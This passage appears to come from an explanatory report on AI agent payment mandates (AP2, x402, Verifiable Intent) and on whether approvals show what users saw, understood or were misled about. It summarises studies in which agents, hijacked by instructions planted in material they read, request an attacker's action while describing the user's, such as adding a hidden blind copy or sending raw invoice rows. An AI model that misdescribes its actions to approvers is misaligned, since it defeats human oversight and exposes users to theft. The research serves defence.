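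The researchers checked this with Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols or finds attacks on them. When they removed H3, Tamarin found the attack with the mismatched card, but the key-level result still held. Without H1, it found an attack in which the agent writes "send 5 to alice" beside a payment of 500 to an attacker. Without H2, the agent can register its own passkey and approve its own requests, so even the key-level result fails. All 53 statements they tested came out as expected, including those they expected to be false.

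### What a truthful card is worth

The same study measured how much the source of the displayed text matters. Its human approvers were all simulated, with assumed habits and error rates, so the results can't show how often people would notice a false card.

The main test used 609 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material that an agent reads. The agent requested the attacker's action while describing the one the user wanted. The simulated approver compared what it saw with the user's task, more carefully than any person would. The attack succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the card, and 3% of the time when the gateway built the card from the action itself. In that 3%, the gateway's policy allowed the action without asking for approval.

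A second simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was on screen. The trusted card also included this explanation, in a box marked untrusted, and the attack succeeded against this approver 54% of the time with either card. Removing the explanation cut the success rate to 5%. A truthful card is therefore of limited use if it appears next to a persuasive false explanation.

Kodathala and colleagues then had 15 language models from nine vendors act as the approver, since some deployed agents already send approvals to a model. Each model judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests. The models caught 30% of the attacks when they saw the agent's descriptions and 98% when they saw the trusted cards. In one example, the user wanted to email a report to their boss, and the agent secretly added a blind copy to another address. All 15 models approved the email when shown the agent's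 description but refused it when shown the trusted card.

The 30% mainly reflects missing information. In several kinds of attack, including the blind copy, the description contained no trace of the problem, so better reasoning couldn't have found it. The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when they saw the trusted cards, and none when they saw the descriptions. Most of those refusals occurred because the test used placeholder text for message bodies, which the models refused to send. Excluding them, the refusal rate with the cards was about 2%.

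Showing only part of the action also let more attacks through. When the agent described its actions honestly, 20% of attacks got past a simulated approver with imperfect attention if the card showed only the payee and amount, compared with 6% for the full card. European law requires payers to see the same two fields. These cover nearly everything that matters in the £8,000 transfer, but they would not tell the laptop buyer which laptops the agent may choose.

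Showing the approval on a separate phone made no measurable difference in these experiments, because the simulated attackers never altered the display on the agent's own computer. The Bybit attackers did alter that kind of display, so the result is a poor reason to drop the second device.

The study also found a weakness in sample code published with AP2. The sample approval card shows the payee's name, which the merchant chooses, while the signed limit applies to the payee's identifier. The code doesn't limit the name's length or handle invisible characters, so two payees can look the same on screen even though their signed identifiers differ. The flaw is in the approval card, not the signed mandate, but a company that used the sample code in its own approval screen would have the same problem.

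### How much of an action a program can show

Building a card from the action assumes that a program can tell what the action does. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) examines this assumption for coding agents, which ask permission before they run commands on a computer. Weng calls the desired property Consent Integrity and gives it four conditions. A trusted program must build the display from the action itself. The display must include every fact relevant to security, such as where data will go. The display and the user's answer must travel over a channel where the agent can't alter what is shown or answer for the user. The approval must permit only that exact action.

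No program can explain every possible command, so Weng settles for a weaker requirement, that any command the program can't classify be shown as "uninspectable" and never as safe. In a test on 1,330 commands from a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary software, the prototype flagged 90.0% and labelled the other 10.0% harmless. It explained the danger in only 405 cases, under a third of the total, and marked the other 792 flagged commands as uninspectable.

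The prototype marked 87.0% of 28,798 examples of normal commands as uninspectable. Trusting more programs would reduce these warnings, but every dangerous command that got through used a program already on the trusted list. Weng built only the parts that analyse an action and tie the approval to it, and assumed the protected channel to the user and the barrier that forces every action through the checker.

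Payments should be easier to display than shell commands. Weng contrasts shell commands with hardware wallets, where the data become readable after light decoding. Light decoding is enough for a plain transfer, but it wasn't enough for the transaction that Bybit's signers approved, which had one instruction nested inside another. A mandate with a fixed set of fields is closer to the plain transfer. Its hardest field to display is the product identifier, because the user recognises a laptop by its name and picture, while the mandate may contain only a stock number. To show the user the right product, the software has to look the number up in the shop's catalogue, and the catalogue has to be correct.

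### When the wallet signs less than the mandate says

A screen can accurately show the whole mandate even when the signature that moves the money covers only part of it. With a card payment, the issuer can check the merchant, amount and expiry before paying. With a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar, only a blockchain program called the token contract can enforce limits on the payment. It reads the fields the user's wallet signed and has no access to the mandate.

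You, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Unbound*, call the difference the "authority gap". They treat a mandate $M$ as the set of transaction histories that it permits, $\text{Auth}(M)$. The wallet's signature $\sigma$ corresponds to the set of histories that someone holding it could make the blockchain accept, $\text{Auth}(\sigma)$. The authority gap is

$$\text{Auth}(\sigma) \setminus \text{Auth}(M),$$

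everything the signature makes possible and the mandate forbids. If a mandate permits one payment of ten tokens but the wallet signs an allowance of ten, the shop's payment firm can take five tokens twice. The total is right, but the user never agreed to two payments.

The researchers compared 12 ways of authorising a payment against nine kinds of limit:

- who receives the money
- the size of each transfer
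- the total
- the deadline
- who may submit the payment
- which order it pays for
- which blockchain it uses
- whether anyone can draw more money afterwards
- whether the user can revoke it

The researchers first derived which limits each method should enforce, then attacked local copies of deployed contract code. All 31,800 trials matched the derivation. The researchers count these as 106 separate checks because outcomes never varied between the 300 random mandates tried for each combination.

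The usual method in x402, Coinbase's system for payments by agents, enforced the payee, amount and deadline, but not who submitted the payment or which order it was for. If a shop sold two laptops at the same price and checked only the payee and amount, one payment could be presented for either. Simple spending allowances were worse because, in every trial, the party holding the allowance could send the money to a different recipient.

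Real payments mostly use the x402 style of signature. A study by You and colleagues sampled 26,653 authorisations for the stablecoin USDC, redeemed between May and November 2026 on Base, a blockchain network run by Coinbase. In 98.7% of cases, anyone who had obtained the signature could have redeemed it. This figure measures exposure, and the researchers did not observe any abuse. A stranger could have submitted the payment early or held it back, but could not have diverted the money, because the payee and amount were fixed. The median payment was about half a cent.

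A wallet can easily bind a signature to a specific order. Each signature includes a nonce, normally a random number, which prevents reuse. If the wallet instead sets the nonce to a hash of the mandate's terms, the shop can recompute the hash and reject a payment meant for a different order. In the trials, this cut successful substitutions from 300 out of 300 to none.

Restricting who may submit the payment is harder. It makes the signature enforce more of the mandate, but it can also mean the wallet shows the user less of it. If an ordinary merchant account receives the money and a separate company submits the payment, the wallet has to name a forwarding contract as the recipient. The researchers tried this in one version of MetaMask, a popular wallet. The wallet displayed the merchant's address for a direct payment, but for the forwarded payment it displayed the contract's address and did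 not mention the merchant. When they changed the order, the only difference on the screen was the nonce, which means nothing to a human reader.

Wallets could solve this by reading the mandate, recomputing the nonce and displaying the merchant, amount and order behind it. You et al. also built a forwarding contract, Mandatelock, which rejected all 10,800 altered mandates in their tests. They proved that it enforces the signed mandate exactly, assuming that trusted software shows the user the mandate and computes the nonce. A false display would defeat that assumption, as it defeats H3 in the analysis of ASU.

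### Mandates as evidence of what the user saw

In a dispute under AP2, the verifier checks both mandates, recomputes the hash of the shop's signed basket, and confirms that each receipt contains the hash of its mandate. According to the specification, the mandates can then serve as "evidence as to what the user, and each role saw".

This claim is sound for the companies involved. A shop "sees" a mandate when its software receives the bytes. The shop's signed receipt contains a hash of those bytes, so the shop would struggle to argue later that it had received something else.

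The user saw a screen, and none of these steps examines a screen. Let $F$ mean that the display was faithful and $V$ that the mandates pass every check. A faithful display and a false one can produce equally valid mandates, so $P(V \mid F)$ and $P(V \mid \text{not } F)$ are about equal. By Bayes' rule, it follows that

$$P(F \mid V) \approx P(F).$$

Someone who was 95% confident in the display before checking the mandates should still be 95% confident afterwards. The mandates show what the user saw only to the extent that there is some other reason to trust the trusted surface. In the Bybit transaction, by Zhou's account, the three signers saw a routine transfer, although the valid signatures and matching hashes would suggest that they saw themselves hand over the wallet.

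The claim needs another qualification when the user is absent. In the laptop case, the user saw only the limits. The closed mandate is evidence of what the agent and the shop agreed on day 9, but the user may never have seen that basket.

AP2's wording can be read as a modest claim, since evidence is weaker than proof. A record from a well-run approval screen is better evidence than the user's memory months later. The hashes can settle a dispute over whether the shop changed the basket after approval, but they don't help if the user claims that the screen showed something else. Investigators then have to examine the software that ran the screen.

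### Signs an agent can check

The relying agent can't see the user's screen, but it can find out how the approval was made. Some of that information is in the signed data, and some has to come from the company that runs the trusted surface.

| Check | What a good result makes unlikely | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The signed challenge is the hash of this mandate | Reuse of an approval for a login or another payment | The page misdescribed the mandate |
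| The browser displayed the payee and amount, and the passkey signed both | A web page that substituted either one | An altered browser, or other terms that the user never saw |
| Trusted code built the approval card from the mandate's fields | A misleading summary by an agent | Somebody altered the code |
| The payee's name has no hidden characters and fits the identifier | Two payees that look alike on screen | The named payee is a fraudster |
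| The wallet's signature covers the order as well as the price | Use of the payment for another order | The wallet showed the user an address they couldn't interpret |
| A second device, run by a different company, displayed the same terms | A fault in one company's software | The user didn't read the second display |

The agent should also compare the signed terms with what the user asked for, if it has a record of the request that the other party couldn't have edited. The 15 models that Kodathala and colleagues tested were good at this comparison when they had the true details, so the agent should read the payee and amount from the mandate itself and disregard any summary sent with it. For example, a £580 laptop from one of three permitted shops fits a request for a laptop, but an £8,000 payment to a new payee fits a request to pay the builder's invoice only if the account details match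 those on the invoice.

If the display is still in doubt, collecting more signatures through the same page won't help, as Bybit found. The agent can contact the user through an independent channel and ask whom they meant to pay and how much. It should let the user answer before reading out the signed terms, because a user who hears "£8,000 to the builder?" may say yes without noticing that the account number is wrong. For a transfer, the user can read out the last few digits of the account number from the builder's original invoice, and the agent can compare them with the mandate.

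## Whether the user understood the terms

Even when the screen shows the terms accurately, the user may misunderstand what they are approving. They may not read the terms, or they may misread them, for example by mistaking the request to approve the £8,000 transfer for a login prompt. They may also read every field correctly but fail to foresee what the terms permit.

The laptop mandate is especially vulnerable to the user failing to foresee a problem. Suppose the user agreed on a model, and the agent drafted a mandate listing every product identifier the manufacturer uses for it. On day 9, one of the three shops offers a version with a German keyboard for £580, built to order and not returnable. The price, shop, identifier and date all pass the checks. The user understood "up to £600" but did not think to mention the keyboard.

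### Why open mandates are harder to understand

To understand a closed mandate, the user has to judge one action. An open mandate permits a whole set of actions. Call that set $A$, and let $W$ be the set of purchases that the user would be happy with. The user can safely approve the limits only if

$$A \subseteq W,$$

or if they have good reason to think that the agent will choose from the part of $A$ that lies inside $W$. Three shops and 40 product identifiers already give 120 combinations, before any differences in delivery, condition or returns. Nobody checks them all.

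The agent's search makes this worse. Laptops with unfamiliar keyboards tend to be cheap because few local buyers want them, and shops often discount goods they won't take back. An agent looking for the lowest price will therefore pick such laptops more often than their share of $A$ would suggest.

In one of Mastercard's examples, the user asks for a racket and some balls from a named shop for under $300, and the agent chooses which ones. A child's racket would satisfy those limits.

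The user can describe the product more closely, but Verifiable Intent doesn't enforce descriptions. If the product name on the approval screen includes "UK keyboard", the user may reasonably assume this is as binding as the £600 limit, yet the verifier will still accept the German version. But the relying agent can read the description as evidence of what the user expected and treat a mismatch as a reason to stop.

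A user can also misunderstand a closed mandate. The user who approves the £8,000 transfer sees the exact payee and amount, but may assume that the bank can reverse it as easily as a card payment.

### Unread and misread terms

Few people read long terms. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) invited 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Its terms of service took about 16 minutes to read, but the median student spent 14 seconds on them. The terms included clauses about sharing data with employers and handing over a first-born child as payment. Of the students, 93% agreed to the terms and 98% missed those clauses. For *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) repeated the test with 500 people aged 50 and over. The terms required users to give up a kidney or other "redundant organ", and 83.4%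 accepted.

Those terms ran to nearly 5,000 words, and the older participants knew they could delete the account afterwards. A mandate fits on one screen and lets an agent spend real money, so people probably read it more carefully. Android's old permission screen is a closer comparison because it showed a short list of what an app could do just before the user installed it.

In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and watched 24 others install a coupon app on their own phones. Of the survey respondents, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. Of the 24, four looked at the permissions list, ten knew about it but didn't look, and ten had never noticed it. Three of those who knew about it said they used to look but had stopped.

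In a quiz on what the permissions meant, only 8 of 302 people answered all three of their questions correctly. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong one. About half the answers were at least partly right, but some of the mistakes were serious. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money". Of the respondents, 35% correctly said it let the app make calls, and 32% thought it let the app charge their credit card.

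Felt and colleagues suspected that people read the heading and guessed the rest. A mandate's approval screen could cause the same error. A user who sees "£600" in large type may mistake it for a total budget, although AP2's amount range applies to each payment.

### What wallet users think they are signing

Users of cryptocurrency wallets approve structured terms with a private key, much as a mandate's signer does. Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, asked 50 of them what they look at before signing. Most said they checked the amount (78%) and the recipient (71%), but few said they checked the expiry time.

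Qin and Duan then compared an ordinary wallet screen with one that added a plain-language explanation and a coloured risk label. One request granted an unlimited allowance, which lets someone else spend the user's entire balance of a token.

| Request | Signed with the ordinary screen | Signed with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless login | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Unlimited allowance | 36.5% | 9.8% |
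| Phishing request | 32.7% | 17.7% |

The explanation made people more willing to sign the harmless request, so it did more than make them nervous. Some of the effect may come from the risk labels, which participants mentioned most often and which a person can follow without understanding the terms. The paper reports a sample of 128 people, but its percentages and statistical tests are consistent with 103.

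With the ordinary screen, participants were about as confident about the unlimited allowance (4.00 out of 5) as about the harmless login (3.88). A user's "yes, I'm sure" therefore gives an agent little evidence of whether they understood.

People also find it easier to understand the normal outcome than the exceptions. *Understanding End-User Perception of Transfer Risks in Smart Contracts* (Panicker, Soremekun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 cryptocurrency users about USDT, a popular stablecoin. Of these, 82.7% understood what a successful transfer would do, but at most 35.8% thought the wallet's screens were enough to understand the risks, such as the transfer failing because the coin's issuer had blacklisted the user. Many confused real risks with invented ones, and those who rated themselves as good programmers did no better.

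### How people approve AI agents' actions

Coding agents ask for approval far more often than shopping agents do, so they provide the best data on habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes, which shows that they do object when they have something meaningful to judge.

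Researchers measured carelessness more directly in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Once in each session, they replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic calls this "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

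These rates allow a rough estimate of what an approval is worth. Suppose that people approve every acceptable action, and 86.4% of dangerous ones. An approval is then only

$$\frac{1}{0.864} \approx 1.16$$

times as likely for an acceptable action as for a dangerous one. An agent that was 90% confident in an action before asking should be about 91% confident after the user approves it. For a user who has already answered 50 prompts, the ratio falls to about 1.05.

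Anthropic published these results to support replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than someone spending £600. But the low stakes don't easily explain the decline over a session, because they were just as low at the start.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code still often approve its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The rate was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference too small to be reliable. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice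 involving agents, and 43% among those who didn't. However, developers who inspected line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to approve several of the riskiest types of action without close review.

Even an attentive user can't learn much from some prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of coding agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the prompt had shown the user a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. Similarly, a stock number on a mandate doesn't show the user which product it refers to.

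*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people who, like most shoppers, did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Those who judged each action blocked about 60% of the excess actions, and those who set rules blocked about 40%.

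People wrote mostly cautious rules. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and "allow" for only 10, but they often said yes when the assistant asked. For example, 61% of the rule-setters whom the assistant asked about a $25 airport lounge pass approved it, compared with 32% of people who judged every action. Perhaps setting rules made them feel already protected. If so, users who have signed an open mandate may be less careful when the agent later asks for confirmation.

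Two features of the study weaken this conclusion. Yan added participants to the rule-setting group after the random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed from the start. Also, an action that went beyond the request could still be welcome. When the assistant offered to call the airport to confirm a flight, 88% of the people judging each action allowed it.

### Approval based on consequences

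*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) presents a prompt designed to describe what an action will lead to. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Malicious instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so a user who sees only this request will probably approve it.

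Their approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, brings the missing information together. It shows the user's original instruction word for word, then the exact action, including the file and recipient. Above the buttons, a sentence states the combined effect, in this case that the attachment contains raw invoice rows and will go to the auditor. The user can open the records behind that sentence. Trusted software compiles them by tracking which files the agent made from which others, without relying on the agent's account. The user still has to judge whether the action breaks the instruction, because the screen doesn't show this.

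Hossain and colleagues tested four screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each. Everyone judged six harmless requests and six that broke the user's instructions.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact action, instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
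| Consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The last two screens contained the same facts, and the one with the consequence statement did better by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points. The test had so few people that the true effect could be anything from a 20-point improvement to a slight worsening. The statement made no difference when the problem depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen. Half the requests in the test were unsafe, which probably kept people more alert than they would be in ordinary use.

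This design would suit the laptop purchase on day 9, when the agent has a specific machine to describe. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that they cared whether an agent's action matched what they wanted and whether they could undo it. The German keyboard is relevant to the first concern and the returns policy to the second. On day 0 there is no machine yet, so the screen could only give examples of what the limits would allow. "This could include a laptop you can't return" would help, but someone would have to think of that example first.

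### Consent under a description

The philosopher Onora O'Neill gives a reason to think that the user never agreed to the German keyboard, even though they agreed to limits that include it. In *Some Limits of Informed Consent* (2003), a paper on medical ethics, she argues that consent, like belief, is a propositional attitude, so people consent to an action under some description of it. If that description entails another and the person doesn't notice, their consent doesn't carry over to the second.

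Her argument blocks the following inference:

1. The user consented to the purchase of a listed laptop for up to £600.
2. Buying this machine is a purchase of a listed laptop for up to £600.
3. Buying this machine is also the purchase of a non-returnable laptop with a German keyboard.
4. So the user consented to the purchase of a non-returnable laptop with a German keyboard.

The first three statements are true, but the fourth doesn't follow from them, because it replaces the description the user agreed to with one they never considered.

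If consent covered only what the buyer had thought about, nobody could delegate a purchase, because every laptop purchase involves details that the buyer never considered, such as the laptop's exact weight or the courier who delivers it. People who delegate also want the agent to settle such details. Tom Dougherty's *The Scope of Consent* (2021) supports a broader view, on which the actions that someone permits depend on the evidence about how to interpret what they said or did, and not only on what they had in mind.

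The reply works for the courier, because the user, if asked beforehand, would probably have said "I don't mind, you choose". It doesn't work for the keyboard, which the user took for granted and never meant to leave to the agent. Dougherty's approach gives the same result, because a request in English for a laptop to use at a British college is good evidence that the user expects a British keyboard. So consent can extend to details that the user left to the agent, but not to those that contradict what they took for granted. Some cases remain unclear, such as a refurbished laptop, which might delight one buyer and annoy another.

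O'Neill accepts that completely specific consent is impossible. She recommends giving people control over how much information they receive and a chance to withdraw their consent. If the laptop can be returned, the user keeps that chance after the purchase, so the agent can tolerate more doubt about what the user understood. The no-returns condition removes that chance, which makes it a bigger problem than the keyboard.

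### When a signature binds someone who didn't read

Under English contract law, people are generally bound by what they sign, even if they haven't read it. Harriet L'Estrange, who ran a café in Wales, signed an order for a cigarette machine without reading the small print, which excluded the usual warranties. The machine didn't work properly, but in *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934) the court held that she was bound by the terms. Lord Justice Scrutton said that, without fraud or misrepresentation, it was "wholly immaterial" whether she had read them. Businesses couldn't rely on signed contracts if customers could escape them by saying they hadn't read them. Consumer law has since softened the rule. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, for example, an unfair term doesn't bind a consumer even if they signed the contract.

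An older exception is *non est factum* (Latin for "it is not my deed"), which makes a document void if it was fundamentally different from what the signer believed and the signer wasn't careless. Courts rarely allow it. In *Saunders v Anglia Building Society* (1970), a 78-year-old widow who had broken her glasses signed a document without reading it. She thought she was giving her house to her nephew, but the document transferred it to his business associate. The House of Lords held her to the document. A user who approved the £8,000 transfer believing it was a login could argue that the two are fundamentally different, but would struggle to show that they had taken care.

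In *Tilden Rent-A-Car v Clendenning* (1978), a customer paid extra for damage cover and signed the rental contract without reading it. The small print withdrew the cover if he drank any alcohol. The Ontario Court of Appeal held that this term didn't bind him, because the company had reason to know that he hadn't read the term and did nothing to point it out. The relying agent is in a similar position to the company when it notices the German keyboard and has no sign that the user knows.

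The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, has a rule for mistakes made with automated systems. Someone who orders 11 laptops instead of one from a shop's website can cancel if the site gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must tell the shop promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. This rule would probably not help the laptop buyer who entered £600, because they made no mistake in entering that figure and their own agent dealt with the shop. The Act also lets two automated agents form a contract that no human has reviewed.

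A confirmation screen usually removes this protection, because it gives the user a chance to correct the error, even if they tap through without reading, as most of Anthropic's testers did. Courts use these rules to decide who bears a loss, and can hold the user to the purchase without believing that they wanted it. The relying agent therefore can't treat a binding signature as evidence that the user understood the terms.

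### Signs of poor understanding

Approval time is the easiest sign of understanding to measure, if the trusted surface records when it displayed the terms and when the user approved them. At an ordinary 175 to 300 words a minute, a 60-word approval screen takes 12 to 21 seconds to read. A user who approves it in two seconds hasn't read it, although they may already know the terms if they dictated them. A long delay proves little, since the user may have put the phone down.

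Other signs come from the user's behaviour before and after signing:

- They had just approved a long series of other prompts, or were logging in to something when the request arrived.
- They accepted every default the agent suggested. A user who lowered the price limit or removed a shop has shown that they read at least that part.
- They later ask something that the mandate already answers, such as "Will you check with me before you buy it?" This user may think that they approved a search.
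- Their own words conflict with the terms. Someone who says "I've got £600 for the laptop and a case" has probably misunderstood a mandate that allows £600 for the laptop alone.

The purchase itself may also give the agent a reason for doubt. Before buying, the agent should look for any feature that most buyers would want to know about but neither the mandate nor the user has mentioned. An unusually low price is a good reason to look harder. If the agent finds such a feature, it should state the fact and ask about it: "This laptop has a German keyboard and you can't return it. Do you still want it?" A general question like "Do you approve this purchase?" will probably get a habitual yes.

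## Whether the user was deceived

A user can read the terms of the £8,000 transfer, understand them and sign willingly, yet believe something false about the reason for paying. The payee and amount on the screen are correct, but the user is wrong about something outside the mandate, such as who controls the account.

A false belief matters only if the user would have refused to sign had they known the truth. Someone who wrongly thinks a shop is family-owned has probably still bought the laptop they wanted. But a user who is moving £8,000 to keep it from thieves would refuse if they knew the receiving account belonged to the thieves.

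### The call from the bank

This crime is called authorised push payment (APP) fraud, because the victim authorises the payment and sends ("pushes") the money. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) describes a version that often starts with a phone call or text from someone claiming to work for the victim's bank. The criminal warns of fraud on the account and tells the victim to move the money to a "safe account", which the criminal controls. Criminals often research the victim first, using data from earlier scams and breaches, to sound genuine.

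If the victim has an AI agent, they might ask it to pay £8,000 to a new account and approve the closed mandate on their own phone with their fingerprint. The key is theirs, the display is accurate, and they may have read the terms more carefully than usual. If the caller also told them to describe the payment as a builder's bill, the mandate would match their request, because the caller dictated both.

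UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, counted 248,070 cases of APP fraud in 2025. Victims lost £576.4 million, 19% more than in 2024, and got back £354.3 million. Four of its eight categories show how varied the false beliefs are:

| Scam | What the user wrongly believes | Cases | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank or police impersonation | The account will keep the money safe | 6,016 | £55.5m | £9,200 |
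| Redirected invoice | The account belongs to the builder or other supplier | 2,305 | £41.3m | £17,900 |
| Purchase | The seller will send the goods | 175,809 | £118.1m | £671 |
| Investment | The investment exists | 14,893 | £221.5m | £14,900 |

The £8,000 transfer is close to the average loss from bank or police impersonation. These scams have become much rarer since 2021, when there were 29,406 cases. UK Finance attributes part of the fall to public campaigns and to warnings that banks show during payments.

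The growth has come from scams in which the money reaches the person the victim meant to pay. Fake sellers, investments, romances and advance fees cost victims £437 million in 2025, up 35%. Automatic checks work poorly against these scams. British banks compare the payee name the customer enters with the name on the account, and a mismatch can expose a redirected invoice or a "safe account" scam. A fraudulent investment firm can pass this check because the account is in its name. According to UK Finance, customers who trust the payee are also likely to go ahead despite warnings.

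The pattern is similar in the rest of Europe. For most electronic payments, banks there must require two independent proofs of identity, such as possession of a phone and a fingerprint. This is called strong customer authentication. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* found that transfers payers were manipulated into making accounted for 74% of the value of fraudulent credit transfers in the European Economic Area in 2024, up from 65% in 2023.

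That 74% covers transfers both with and without strong authentication, but the report's other figures give a minimum for the overlap. Customers strongly authenticated 77% of electronic credit transfers by value. Those transfers had a higher fraud rate than the exempt ones, so they must account for more than 77% of the money lost. The share that involved both manipulation and strong authentication is therefore at least

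$$0.74 + 0.77 - 1 = 0.51,$$

or about half, assuming that the 74% also holds for electronic transfers alone. Strong authentication doesn't cause the higher fraud rate. Banks exempt many transfers that criminals rarely target, such as those between a customer's own accounts. But in about half of this fraud by value, or more, the real customer passed the security check and sent the money to a criminal.

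### *Philipp v Barclays*

In 2018 a fraudster persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband to move £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. The case summary in the UK Supreme Court's *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)* (2023) records that he posed as an operative of Britain's financial regulator, working with the National Crime Agency. A police officer came to their home and warned them that they were being defrauded, according to Wedlake Bell's *Quincecare Duty Redefined* (2023), but Mrs Philipp still went to her branch of Barclays and ordered the payment.

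UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2023) reports that Mrs Philipp's husband falsely told the cashier he had dealt with the receiving company before. Barclays telephoned Mrs Philipp before each of the two transfers, and both times she confirmed that she wanted to go ahead. A bank can hardly get better evidence that a customer authorised a payment. The calls didn't help because Barclays asked her to confirm her instruction, but she was mistaken about the reason for making the payment.

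Mrs Philipp sued, arguing that Barclays should not have paid if it had reasonable grounds to believe that someone was defrauding her. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in July 2023. It held that if a customer has the money and gives a clear instruction, the bank must carry it out promptly and need not consider whether the payment is wise. A bank could agree to different terms with its customers, but Barclays had not. The court let her pursue a separate claim that the bank was too slow in trying to recover the money.

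Her lawyers had relied on an older case, *Barclays Bank v Quincecare*, about payments ordered by a customer's dishonest agent. For example, a director authorised to sign for a company might order the bank to send him the company's money. The company never gave him authority to steal from it, so a bank with reasonable grounds for suspicion must check with the company before paying. The Supreme Court held that this reasoning doesn't apply when the customer gives the order herself, because there is no doubt that the order is hers.

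The £8,000 mandate resembles *Philipp* because the user signed the exact payment. The laptop mandate is closer to *Quincecare* if the shopping agent appears to be steering the user's money to an accomplice. However, *The Next AI Frontier*, by lawyers at the American firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that courts have yet to apply the law of agency to autonomous AI systems. An agent that has been tricked also differs from a director who steals.

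*Philipp* settled what Barclays owed under its contract. It didn't hold that Mrs Philipp wanted criminals to have her money, so a relying agent can accept the judgment and still doubt that a deceived user wants the payment. The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 now also let a British bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud delay a payment for up to four business days while it makes enquiries.

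### Reimbursement

The Supreme Court left it to Parliament and regulators to decide who should bear these losses. Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of APP fraud, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. The rules cover individuals, charities and very small businesses, for payments of up to £85,000 between UK accounts. The sending bank may deduct an excess of £100. It can reject a claim for lack of care only if the customer was grossly negligent, and it can't use that ground against a customer whose vulnerability left them open to the scam.

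The Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which introduced the scheme, reports that victims recovered £316 million in the first 18 months, or 88% of the money lost in eligible cases. Banks rejected only 3% of claims for the victim's lack of care. The user who sent £8,000 to a British account would therefore probably get most of it back. The scheme would not have reimbursed Mrs Philipp, because her money went abroad.

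The regulator has found no sign that guaranteed refunds have made people careless, as some critics feared they would. An independent review found that the policies had reduced fraud losses in their first year, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). But UK Finance reports that losses through Faster Payments, the main system the rules cover, rose by 20% in 2025. Both findings can be true if losses would have risen further without the rules.

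The regulator defines an APP scam as one in which a consumer is deceived into sending a payment. The user who took the fake bank's call fits this definition. The laptop purchase fits it less well, because a false listing may deceive only the agent, nine days after the user signed. Banks and courts may have to decide whether deceiving an agent counts as deceiving its user.

In the European Economic Area, customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, according to the EBA and ECB. Under the deal negotiators reached in November 2025 on the EU's forthcoming Payment Services Regulation, a bank would have to refund a customer tricked by a fraudster impersonating the bank, provided the customer reports the fraud to the police and tells the bank. An online platform that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it would have to compensate the bank. The refund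 rule wouldn't cover a customer who knowingly paid a stranger for a laptop that never arrived.

A refund right doesn't show that the user wanted the payment, but it reduces what a mistake would cost them. The agent should therefore check whether the payment is eligible for a refund before relying on that right. A stablecoin payment, for example, falls outside the British scheme.

### False listings

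A seller can also deceive the user. In a purchase scam, a criminal advertises an item such as a phone or computer at a low price, often on social media, and persuades the buyer to pay by bank transfer instead of through the platform's secure payment system. UK Finance puts the average loss at £671, a little more than the £580 price of the laptop.

The shop's signature on the basket protects the offer from tampering, but a dishonest seller can sign an offer for a laptop that doesn't exist. Limiting the mandate to three named shops protects the user better, provided the shops are honest. If one of them is a marketplace, the user may have trusted its name without realising that anybody can sell there.

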